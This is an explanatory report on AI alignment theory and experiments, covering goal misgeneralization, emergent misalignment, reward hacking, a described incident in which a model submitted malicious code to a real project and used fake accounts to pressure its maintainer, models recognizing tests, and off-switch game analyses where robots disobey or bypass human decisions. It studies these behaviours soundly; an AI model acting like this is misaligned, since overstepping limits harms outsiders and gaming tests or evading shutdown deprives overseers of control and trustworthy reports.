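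Another candidate is corrigibility, a machine's willingness to let its operators correct it, change it or shut it down. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* suggests that corrigibility may be simpler than everything people want out of life, meaning that it needs a shorter program. Although human values are complex, a much simpler goal might therefore be enough for an AI to keep people safe.

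### Counting the bits

LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* infers from the complexity of human values that "a random AGI is highly unlikely to maximize human / humane values". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of tasks that people can. The claim is hard to dispute for an AGI picked at random, but how much it implies about an AGI that people build depends on how they build it.

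Suppose an acceptable mind must have the right value for each of 1,000 bits. If nobody influences them and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of getting them all right is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Now suppose training reliably settles 990 of the bits correctly and leaves 10 to chance. The chance rises to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, and it rises further if a few of those 10 bits can be wrong without doing harm.

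| Bits that training gets right | Bits left to chance | Harmless errors | Chance of an acceptable mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | none | about 1 in 10³⁰¹ |
| 990 | 10 | none | about 0.1% |
| 990 | 10 | up to 3 | about 17% |
| 990 | 10 | up to 5 | about 62% |
| 990 | 10 | up to 7 | about 95% |

Acceptable minds are equally rare in the first two rows, but the chance of getting one differs by a factor of about 10²⁹⁸. Their rarity is a reason to expect failure only if the builders' methods do little to favour them.

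Without training, tolerating some errors would not help much. If up to 100 of the 1,000 bits could be wrong, a random draw would still succeed less than once in 10¹⁵⁰ tries. Training that only makes each bit likely to be right can help a great deal. If each of the last 10 bits independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, all 10 will be right about 90 percent of the time. But if the same is true of all 1,000 bits, they will all be right only about once in 23,000 tries, so a method that is reliable on each detail can still fail when many details must all be right.

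These numbers are invented. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe an acceptable mind, how many of them training settles, or how many errors people could survive. The bits also may not be independent, since a single fact about how a system learns might settle hundreds of them at once, rightly or wrongly.

### Engineers do not draw minds at random

The obvious objection to the argument from rarity is that nobody builds a machine by picking a design at random. The philosopher Colin Allen made a version of this objection in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Allen agreed that engineering explores only a tiny part of the space of designs, but pointed out that engineers inherit designs, then modify, test and refine them. To judge the danger, people need to know which path engineers are taking. If superhuman AI developed from self-driving cars, the risks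 might differ from those of AI that developed from military robots.

*Counting arguments and AI*, an essay on a personal blog, compares arguments from rarity to creationists' calculations that life could not have arisen by chance, which leave out the small steps by which natural selection works. The essay likens this to concluding that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. It adds that working designs tend to resemble other working designs, so a search that starts from one doesn't have to cover the whole space of possible designs.

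Yudkowsky had already accepted the main point in his 2006 chapter. Almost no arrangement of a Toyota Corolla's atoms makes a usable car, he observed, and anyone assembling the atoms at random would wait many times the age of the universe for one. Factories still make Corollas every day because the designers are aiming for a car. He used the example to explain optimization processes, his term for systems that can hit a small target in a large space of possibilities.

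Yudkowsky made a similar point about computer chips. No general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers can still build chips that multiply, because they restrict themselves to designs they understand. In the same way, he thought, researchers don't have to predict what an arbitrary AI would do. He described their task as "choosing into existence" one particular powerful process and having good reason to say it will be beneficial. The 2010 paper likewise describes the challenge as selecting, from the space of possible minds, an AI that prefers to be friendly.

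This reply drops the inference from the size of the space to the probability of disaster, but keeps the claim that hitting a small target requires good aim. The more bits that have to be right, the more information the builders must somehow put into the design. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would build an AI by combining algorithms that worked, without understanding how the whole system worked, and would believe it friendly anyway. He compared this to alchemists who had good reasons to want gold but no good reason to think their recipe would make it.

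A Corolla's designers could also find out whether the car worked by driving it. An AI's builders may have no equivalent test, because an AI can behave well whether or not it cares about people. Selecting for good behaviour may therefore not produce an AI that cares about people.

### Minds that people grow

Yudkowsky and Soares base the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this difference between behaviour and goals. They describe modern AIs as grown rather than crafted. Developers start with a network of billions of numbers, score its behaviour, and use gradient descent to adjust each number slightly in the direction that improves the score. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Developers choose what to score, but they do not write the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

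The two authors use an example on the book's website to explain why an AI may end up with goals its developers did not intend. They imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The trained AI might like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks from the owner, or seeing bright colours. Most likely it would have a mixture of such preferences. Any of these could lead it to paint the barn, so the owner cannot tell from the painted barn which ones the AI has. A more capable AI might satisfy them in ways that have nothing to do with barns.

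Of the 1,000 bits, training can directly settle only those that affect behaviour during training. Arbital raises the same concern about an AI that learns values from examples, since the examples may never distinguish what people want from something close to it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that much of the training data would fit both what helps a user and what makes the user report being helped.

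*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also on the website, explains why they expect training to produce the wrong preferences. Gradient descent tends to produce whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. They compare this to the evolution of squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct. Squirrels' ancestors had to get through the winter before any of them had a brain that could plan to survive and reproduce, so evolution gave them a simple urge to hide nuts. The human taste for sweet and fatty food has a similar history. It led people to nourishing food until they invented snacks, as Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking, using the example of Oreos.

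The comparison with squirrels does not fit language models very well. Developers first train these models to predict large amounts of text, then train them to be helpful. By the second stage, a model has already learned something about what helping people involves, so training may not have to rely on a crude substitute for that goal, as evolution did. But understanding a goal does not guarantee adopting it, and the ambiguity in the training data would remain.

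Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI training with human evolution as a whole. Natural selection "trained" people to pass on their genes, but most people show little interest in donating to sperm and egg banks, which could give them hundreds of offspring. They ran an online poll in which a mysterious being offered, for one dollar, to put one of the respondent's chromosomes into each of a million children. This would pass on as much of the respondent's DNA as having tens of thousands of ordinary children, yet about 49 percent of more than 1,500 respondents refused. They warn against taking the poll too seriously, because some people may have distrusted the being and Yudkowsky's followers are not typical of the public.

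Evolution is good evidence that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another, but it is weaker evidence about how often this will happen when people do the selecting. Natural selection had no mechanism for detecting that humans were acquiring the wrong goals and correcting them. Animal breeders can see when they are getting the wrong traits and change their methods, and over many generations they have made dogs friendly to people by choosing which ones to breed. But no breed of dog has become more capable than its breeders, so breeding does not show whether dogs would stay friendly if they did.

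In their 2025 argument, Yudkowsky and Soares still rely partly on counting, but they count the sets of motives that would produce good behaviour in training rather than all possible minds. They hold that few of these sets include the right kind of concern for people. Again, the count gives a probability only with a premise about which motives training favours. Yudkowsky and Soares do not assume that every set is equally likely, since they think gradient descent favours easy mechanisms. Their pessimism therefore depends on concern for people not being an easy mechanism. A critic could answer that it might be easy for a system trained on human writing. Experiments on the goals that AI systems actually learn provide more direct evidence on this than any count of possible minds.

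### Would a little concern be enough?

Even a little concern for people might seem to be enough. People set aside some land and money for animals that have no power over them. A superintelligence with millions of preferences might similarly spend a billionth of the universe's resources on letting free people have what they want, which would be plenty for everyone alive.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this hope is probably an illusion. They doubt that AIs would pick up preferences from every idea in their training data. If an AI did pick up a small preference about people, its other preferences would probably distort it. Just as humans who want to preserve nature might remove parasites that cause agony if they could, an AI that wanted to preserve people might alter them to suit its tastes.

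There are also many versions of "letting people have what they want". An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that every animal counts as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They think that caring about people in the right way is "a small, narrow target", but that people could hit it with enough understanding.

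The examples show that concern for people could take terrible forms, but they do not establish that training would produce one of them. The list also sets a high standard, because some of the outcomes on it result from an AI misusing complete control of the future. An AI that declined to take control would not cause those outcomes, however odd its other preferences were.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this possibility in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to the book. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with strange motives might still turn down chances to seek power over people, but he thinks relying on this in machines smarter than humans is extremely dangerous. If people have to rely on it with early generations of such AI, he thinks they should quickly switch to another approach.

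## Whether a trained AI pursues the objective it was given

Suppose an AI's designers wrote an objective that ranked every possible outcome as people would want. On Russell's 2022 account, this would remove the danger of indifference, because the danger comes from mistakes in the objectives people put into machines. On Yudkowsky's account, the danger would remain, because training might produce a mind with some other goal that happened to earn good scores.

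Researchers can run this test in a simple video game, where they know exactly what they want, but not on human values, for which nobody has a perfect objective. They have also trained language models on narrow tasks and looked for behaviour the tasks did not require.

### A wrong objective or a wrong goal

In a hypothetical game, an agent should collect a coin, which lies at the right-hand end of every training level. As a shortcut, the designers reward the agent for reaching the right-hand end instead of for collecting the coin. The agent learns to run right and gets the full reward. If somebody then moves the coin to the middle of the level, the agent runs past it to the end and still gets the full reward. The agent has pursued the objective it was given, but that objective was wrong. This is the King Midas problem, and a better reward would fix it.

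Suppose the designers reward the agent only for collecting the coin, which is what they want. The agent may still learn to run to the right, since in training that always leads to the coin. When somebody moves the coin, the agent runs past it and gets no reward. The reward was already correct, so a better one would not have helped. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system, once conditions change, competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

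An agent's behaviour would look the same whether it had been given the wrong objective or its goal had misgeneralized, but its score would differ. Langosco, Koch and colleagues explained in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a system with a wrong objective scores well while doing the wrong thing, whereas a system whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly on the measure used to train it.

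As in the barn-painting example, any goal that leads to the same behaviour in training earns the same score. The goal the system ends up with depends on what its network learns most easily, and partly on chance. Langosco and colleagues expect it to be a substitute that is simpler than the intended objective or brings reward more often. They trace public discussion of this worry back to at least 2016, when Yudkowsky and others raised it.

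*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal, from plain incompetence. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert player that knew the order went round with it, and the agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they replaced the expert with a player that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around every obstacle and followed that player instead. It kept losing points and did worse than if it had stood still, although it could see its own rewards.

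### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues ran the coin test in CoinRun, a video game that generates its own levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points. The coin is the only thing that earns points, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. In the training levels, the coin was always against a wall at the right-hand end. The researchers then put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

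In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers repeated the training with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps and saw the same failure, so too little training does not explain it.

The agent's network had two parts: a critic, which estimated how promising a situation was, and an actor, which chose the moves. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

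When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic still gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor steered the agent through it all 114 times the agent got there. The actor and critic, two parts of one small network, had therefore learned different substitutes for the same objective. This fits poorly with how Russell and Yudkowsky usually write, as if a machine had a single goal that somebody could in principle name.

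Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent far better at going for it, and more variety helped further. *CoinRun* also describes a different agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn in the changed levels, without any reward there.

The original training levels gave the agent no way to tell "go right" from "get the coin", but Shah and colleagues found a similar failure where the training did contain the necessary information. In their game, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn no points. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and so collected fewer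 apples, even though its training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included some time without monsters, didn't make this mistake.

In these experiments, a correct reward did not guarantee the right goal, which supports Yudkowsky on the question the perfect-objective test was meant to settle. They give less support to his pessimism, because the wrong goals were easy to understand afterwards and a little more variety in training removed most of the problem. An agent that sees only a game screen also cannot find out what its designers intended, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people want.

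Varied training may be harder to provide where it matters most. If the important change is from a situation where people can overrule the machine to one where they can't, developers cannot safely train it in the second situation. They can only simulate that situation, and the machine may detect the simulation.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

Experiments on language models have produced a less clear-cut result. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model further training, using 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer contained code with a security flaw and no warning about it.

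The model learned the task and wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests. Its answers to questions unrelated to programming also changed. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model rate how harmful the answers were. About 20 percent were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With GPT-4.1, a more capable model, the figure was about 50 percent. Some misaligned answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues call this broader change emergent misalignment.

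In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. In that case the assistant was no longer deceiving anybody. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the intention behind the examples as well as to their content.

The researchers trained the model to do something bad, so a defender of Russell could say that they got what they asked for and more. But the training objective doesn't by itself explain the additional misbehaviour, because a model that wrote insecure code and stayed polite about everything else would have met it too. *Knowingly Wrong* (Soligo et al., 2026), a later paper on the same phenomenon, argues that the training process finds broad misalignment more easily than misbehaviour limited to code. This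 fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training favours whatever mechanism most easily improves the score.

The bad behaviour can spread through data that look harmless. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. Inspecting those sequences for a badly written objective would not have revealed the problem.

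Yet emergent misalignment is a poor match for the mind Yudkowsky warns about. Betley and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is scattered and serves no apparent goal. A model that praises Nazis in some answers and behaves normally in most others is not carrying out a plan. It is not indifferent to people either, since saying that AI should enslave humans sounds more like the kind of malice familiar from fiction.

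### When the training reward has a loophole

Developers may teach a model bad behaviour by accident. If they reward it for writing programs that pass a set of tests, for example, it may learn to alter the tests instead of writing a better program. Exploiting a loophole like this is called reward hacking.

*Knowingly Wrong* cites two studies in which models that learned to cheat at their tasks (reward hacking) began to misbehave in other ways (emergent misalignment). Taylor and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with specially constructed tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it also arises in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training that companies use for their actual products.

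Fixed objectives explain the cheating here, and the range of possible minds explains its spread to other misconduct. The loophole is the kind of wrong objective Russell describes, because the developers wanted working programs but rewarded passed tests. If the tests had been impossible to cheat, training would not have rewarded cheating. But a model that only pursued this wrong objective would have cheated on tests and done nothing else unusual. The spread to other misconduct depends on how training generalizes, which the developers did not specify in the reward.

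The Anthropic result therefore supports Russell's view more than CoinRun does, since it suggests that getting objectives right would also prevent some bad goals from forming. But it would not prevent all of them. *Knowingly Wrong* also cites Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), who found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning with rewards that had no harmful content.

### An AI that knew its target was real

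A July 2026 incident is relevant to the difference between knowing what people want and caring about it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

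In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a "persona", as if a real person were part of the exercise. If it had made an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it.

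Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, using a simulator to supply the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

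With about four added statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it continued attacking just as often as before. With all 16 statements, it continued in all 25 runs. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident itself from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

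While attacking, Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, which complicates the natural reading that the model knew and did not care. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for this claim. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. Another was that the clock showed the year 2026, which was correct. All these arguments supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead, and the researchers describe this as a form of motivated reasoning.

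A wholly indifferent agent would not need to decide that its victim was imaginary. The excuses might therefore reflect a concern about harm that was too weak to outweigh finishing the task. They might also be a habit of giving acceptable reasons, with no concern behind it. Many other runs contained no excuses. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

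In a further experiment, the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. By contrast, 16 statements that the target was a real outsider had stopped none of the attacks. This is what one would expect if the model gives weight to its instructions and little to the person it might hurt, but the runs all start from a single incident, so they cannot establish that it does.

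Järviniemi and colleagues suggest two causes, and each fits a different explanation. Training may have rewarded finishing tasks so heavily that it favoured reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions. That would be a flawed objective, as Russell's argument predicts. Alternatively, training against harmful conduct may have worked for direct questions without carrying over to long and difficult tasks, which would be close to goal misgeneralization. Telling which is right would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model, which the AISI researchers did not have.

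The incident is evidence against the more hopeful idea that a machine able to understand what people want will act on it. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harm, but the answer made no difference to what it did. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky holds this hopeful view, but it is a common reason for dismissing both of them.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Five of the six others in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

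AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while none of the other six exceeded 8 percent. Anthropic's later models almost never did it, but they suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The later models may have become better behaved or just better at recognizing a test.

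### What Russell now says about language models

Russell's claim that people insert the dangerous objectives suits the kind of AI he expected in 2022. In that essay, he predicted that the field would move from training large networks end to end back to building systems from separate parts with clear meanings. An engineer could probably point to where such a system holds its objective. Russell also wrote that deep learning systems pick up accidental regularities in their training data, which is how the CoinRun agent went wrong. But he treated this as a reason they perform badly, not as a way for them to acquire goals.

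The field went on building language models by training them on vast amounts of text, a method Russell called "intrinsically unsafe" at an event in New Delhi in February 2026. He said developers could not solve the problem with superficial fixes. Mint (2026) reported the remark but gave no reason for it. One reason may be that he expects machines to pick up a wish to stay alive by imitating people.

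This departs from what he wrote in 2022. Developers who train a model to predict the next word do not insert a wish to survive. If the model acquires one, it comes from the people whose writing it imitates. A defender of the earlier claim could reply that people chose imitation as the training objective, and that this was the mistake. But if choosing a training objective counts as inserting whatever goal the model learns from it, then the designers of CoinRun also inserted the goal of running to the right, and no result could show the claim to be false.

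In an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR (*TI pioneer*), Russell still blames incomplete objectives and still wants AI that is never completely sure what its objective is. He now also thinks chatbots flatter their users because reinforcement learning has trained them to please.

Russell has thus moved closer to Yudkowsky about where an AI's goals can come from, but not about what those goals are like. Yudkowsky expects training to produce goals that people would find bizarre, whereas Russell worries about machines acquiring a very ordinary human goal, the wish to stay alive, which he thinks doesn't belong in them.

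Goal misgeneralization is also a problem for Russell's own proposal that machines should be uncertain about human preferences. The problem does not arise if engineers can program that uncertainty directly. But if they have to train a network until it asks permission and accepts correction, the network might do those things for the wrong reasons and stop when conditions change.

### Whether human writing makes concern easier to learn

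Training on human writing may make human-like concern easier to reach than either Russell or Yudkowsky suggests. A language model can already portray both kind and cruel people before anyone rewards it for being helpful, so later training may only have to pick out a decent character. In the earlier example, choosing a character might settle hundreds of the 1,000 bits at once.

Research on emergent misalignment offers some support. Betley and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found a feature inside a model that they associate with a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. One plausible explanation is that callousness, deceit and a taste for domination often go together in the characters people write about, so a model that learns one tends to pick up the others. Good traits might also go together.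 Wang and colleagues also found that a small amount of further training on harmless examples, even from an unrelated narrow field, notably reduced the misalignment.

If this is right, training produces less arbitrary goals than the barn-painting example suggests, and a developer who gets an AI's character roughly right may not have to train many of the details separately.

But a bad character seems easy to reach for the same reason, since 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to produce one. The character may also depend on the situation. Betley and colleagues found that misaligned answers became more common when they asked for answers in the form of code, as in the training. *Knowingly Wrong* cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), which found that after later training on harmless data, a model can pass general tests but still give misaligned answers to prompts that resemble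 the original training. This could explain some of the improvement that Wang and colleagues saw.

Mythos 5 is a harder case for this view. Like other language models, it had learned from human writing, and its answers about harm were often what a decent person would say. Its concern for people, if it had any, failed during a long task in which harming someone looked useful. Reinforcement learning on such tasks rewards results rather than acting like a decent person, so it may weaken whatever the model learned from human writing.

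A fair test would check whether a model's concern for people lasts through long tasks that it does not recognize as tests. Such tests are becoming difficult to build. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the July incident because it so often concluded that its surroundings were simulated.

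## How uncertainty about the objective can make a machine defer

A machine whose only goal was to satisfy human preferences might still stop people from switching it off if it was sure it knew what they wanted and thought they were making a mistake. Russell's second principle therefore requires the machine to be uncertain about human preferences. He and his colleagues used two mathematical models, the assistance game and the off-switch game, to work out when this uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer to people.

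### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on θ, a number or list of numbers that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior, the probability it gives to each possible value of θ before seeing any evidence. In each round, both choose an action and see what the other did, and the robot uses the person's action to update its probabilities. Both aim for the highest expected total payoff.

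In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) developed the model from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a robot infers what a person wants by watching them do a task. The older technique assumes that the person does the task as well as possible, but in an assistance game the person may do it differently to teach the robot.

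In their example, a person needs paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would infer a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, which loses 0.02 in the first round but makes the robot's work worth 4.1 more. The shared payoff gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither behavior has to be programmed in.

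Most early assistance games had about ten possible values of θ or fewer, although *AssistanceZero* (2025) later used about 10⁴⁰⁰.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question of control to a single decision. A robot considers an action whose value to a person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to decide. Acting at once represents any way of avoiding human control, such as disabling the off switch.

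| Robot's choice | Payoff if she would allow the action | Payoff if she would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The person knows U, but the robot does not. Suppose she is perfectly rational, meaning here that she allows the action if U is zero or more and presses the switch if U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

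The proof compares waiting with each alternative. If the action is good, the person allows it, so waiting gives the same result as acting at once. If the action is bad, waiting gives 0 and acting gives a loss. Waiting therefore beats acting by the expected size of the losses it avoids. It beats switching off by the expected benefit of the good actions that she allows. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the smaller of these two amounts:

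Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

Here P is the probability the robot gives to an event, and E is the average it expects if that event occurs. Neither amount can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The robot's objective is a good result for the person, and it can learn from her decision whether its action would produce one. It does not need to value obedience or shutdown for their own sake. Yudkowsky, Soares and two colleagues tried a different approach in 2015, adding a term to a robot's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

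The robot's payoff in the game is, by assumption, the person's payoff. The robot is therefore not indifferent to begin with, so the game does not show how to give a machine concern for people. The theorem is about a different danger, that a machine with the right goal might be too sure of how to achieve it.

### Russell's hotel example

In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the theorem with Rob, a robot assistant that must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, the middle of that range. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the result is worth 0, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

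Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a more confident Rob, which thinks the value lies anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is now worth 40. Alice will approve with 90 percent probability, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the benefit has fallen from 8 to 0.5 because Rob expects only a 10 percent chance of a bad booking, with an average loss of 5.

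So far, Alice has always given the right answer. Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, however good or bad the hotel is for her. She then rejects some bookings she would have liked and approves some she will regret. In the first case, asking is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e. In the second, it is worth 40.5(1 − e) − 0.5e, or 40.5 − 41e.

| Value Rob expects | Booking at once | Asking | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
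|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | about 1.2% |

Neth calculated the 1.2 percent threshold. The formulas and the 31 percent threshold are this report's own extension. The two thresholds show how little human error a confident machine will tolerate. The uncertain Rob would ask an owner who was wrong 25 percent of the time, while the confident Rob would ignore one who was wrong 2 percent of the time.

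### Why the machine must be able to learn

Uncertainty alone would not make Rob ask, as with the gardening robot that could never learn whether its owner was fond of the old tree. If Rob were uncertain but could not contact Alice, it would act on the average value of booking, which is 10, and book.

The same is true of any uncertainty that the machine cannot reduce. If a robot gives probability p₁ to the utility function U₁, p₂ to U₂, and so on, the expected utility of an action a is

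p₁U₁(a) + p₂U₂(a) + …

This sum is itself a fixed utility function, so such a robot acts like one built on the standard model. In the office-supplies game, suppose the robot starts with every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and knows that the person makes two staples only if θ is below 1/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot sees the person make two staples and is then left to work alone, it acts as though θ were exactly 1/6 and makes 90 staples. Its remaining uncertainty about θ no longer affects what it does.

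Evidence changes this because the robot can wait for it before choosing. Alice's answer lets Rob book the hotel only if it is good for her, and the rise from 10 to 18 comes entirely from that answer.

The answer also has to depend on what Alice wants. Suppose a power cut had an even chance of stopping the booking. Waiting to see whether the power failed would be worth 5, half the value of booking at once, so Rob would book before the power could fail. A robot that regarded its owner's decisions as equally random would have the same reason to bypass them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the robot protects its off switch because a person who presses it gives information about U.

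They also acknowledge an important limitation. In their model, the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. If it could learn the same thing in another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. A machine may also have no reason to defer once it has learned all it expects to learn, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference.

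### When people make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a machine should always defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do and the child is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong. In general, they find that a robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the person becomes less reliable.

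How people make mistakes also matters. The calculation above assumes that Alice is as likely to approve a disastrous booking as a slightly disappointing one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The probability that a person allows an action is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic the person is. If β is close to 0, almost every decision is right. If β is very large, the decisions are close to coin tosses. Applying this model to the confident Rob, again as an extension worked out here, asking pays until β reaches about 6.6. At that point Alice gives the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time, many times the earlier limit of 1.2 percent. Rob can tolerate more errors because most of them concern bookings that hardly matter to her.

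Making the robot extremely uncertain would not be a good solution, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot tell which action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. Engineers who sell robots may therefore have a commercial reason to make them more confident than is safe, though the simulations concern only a small game.

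In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, drop the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Their robot receives a long series of orders. After each one, it uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then decides whether to obey. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it can serve the person better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, obedience fell as the robot learned, until the robot obeyed only orders to take the best available action.

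This is good for the person as long as the robot's model of human preferences is right. Suppose a robot orders meals and assumes that its owner cares only about price and taste. The owner has a nut allergy and asks for a dish that costs more and tastes blander than the alternatives. No preference about price and taste would explain this order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and buys something else. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot will follow an order only if some preferences in its model could justify it.

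In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out things people cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the fully obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots a more complex model of human preferences when in doubt. They also suggest checking how a robot responds to a person's first order, which it should nearly always obey under one common method of estimating preferences. If the robot is often about to disobey first orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should go back to obeying.

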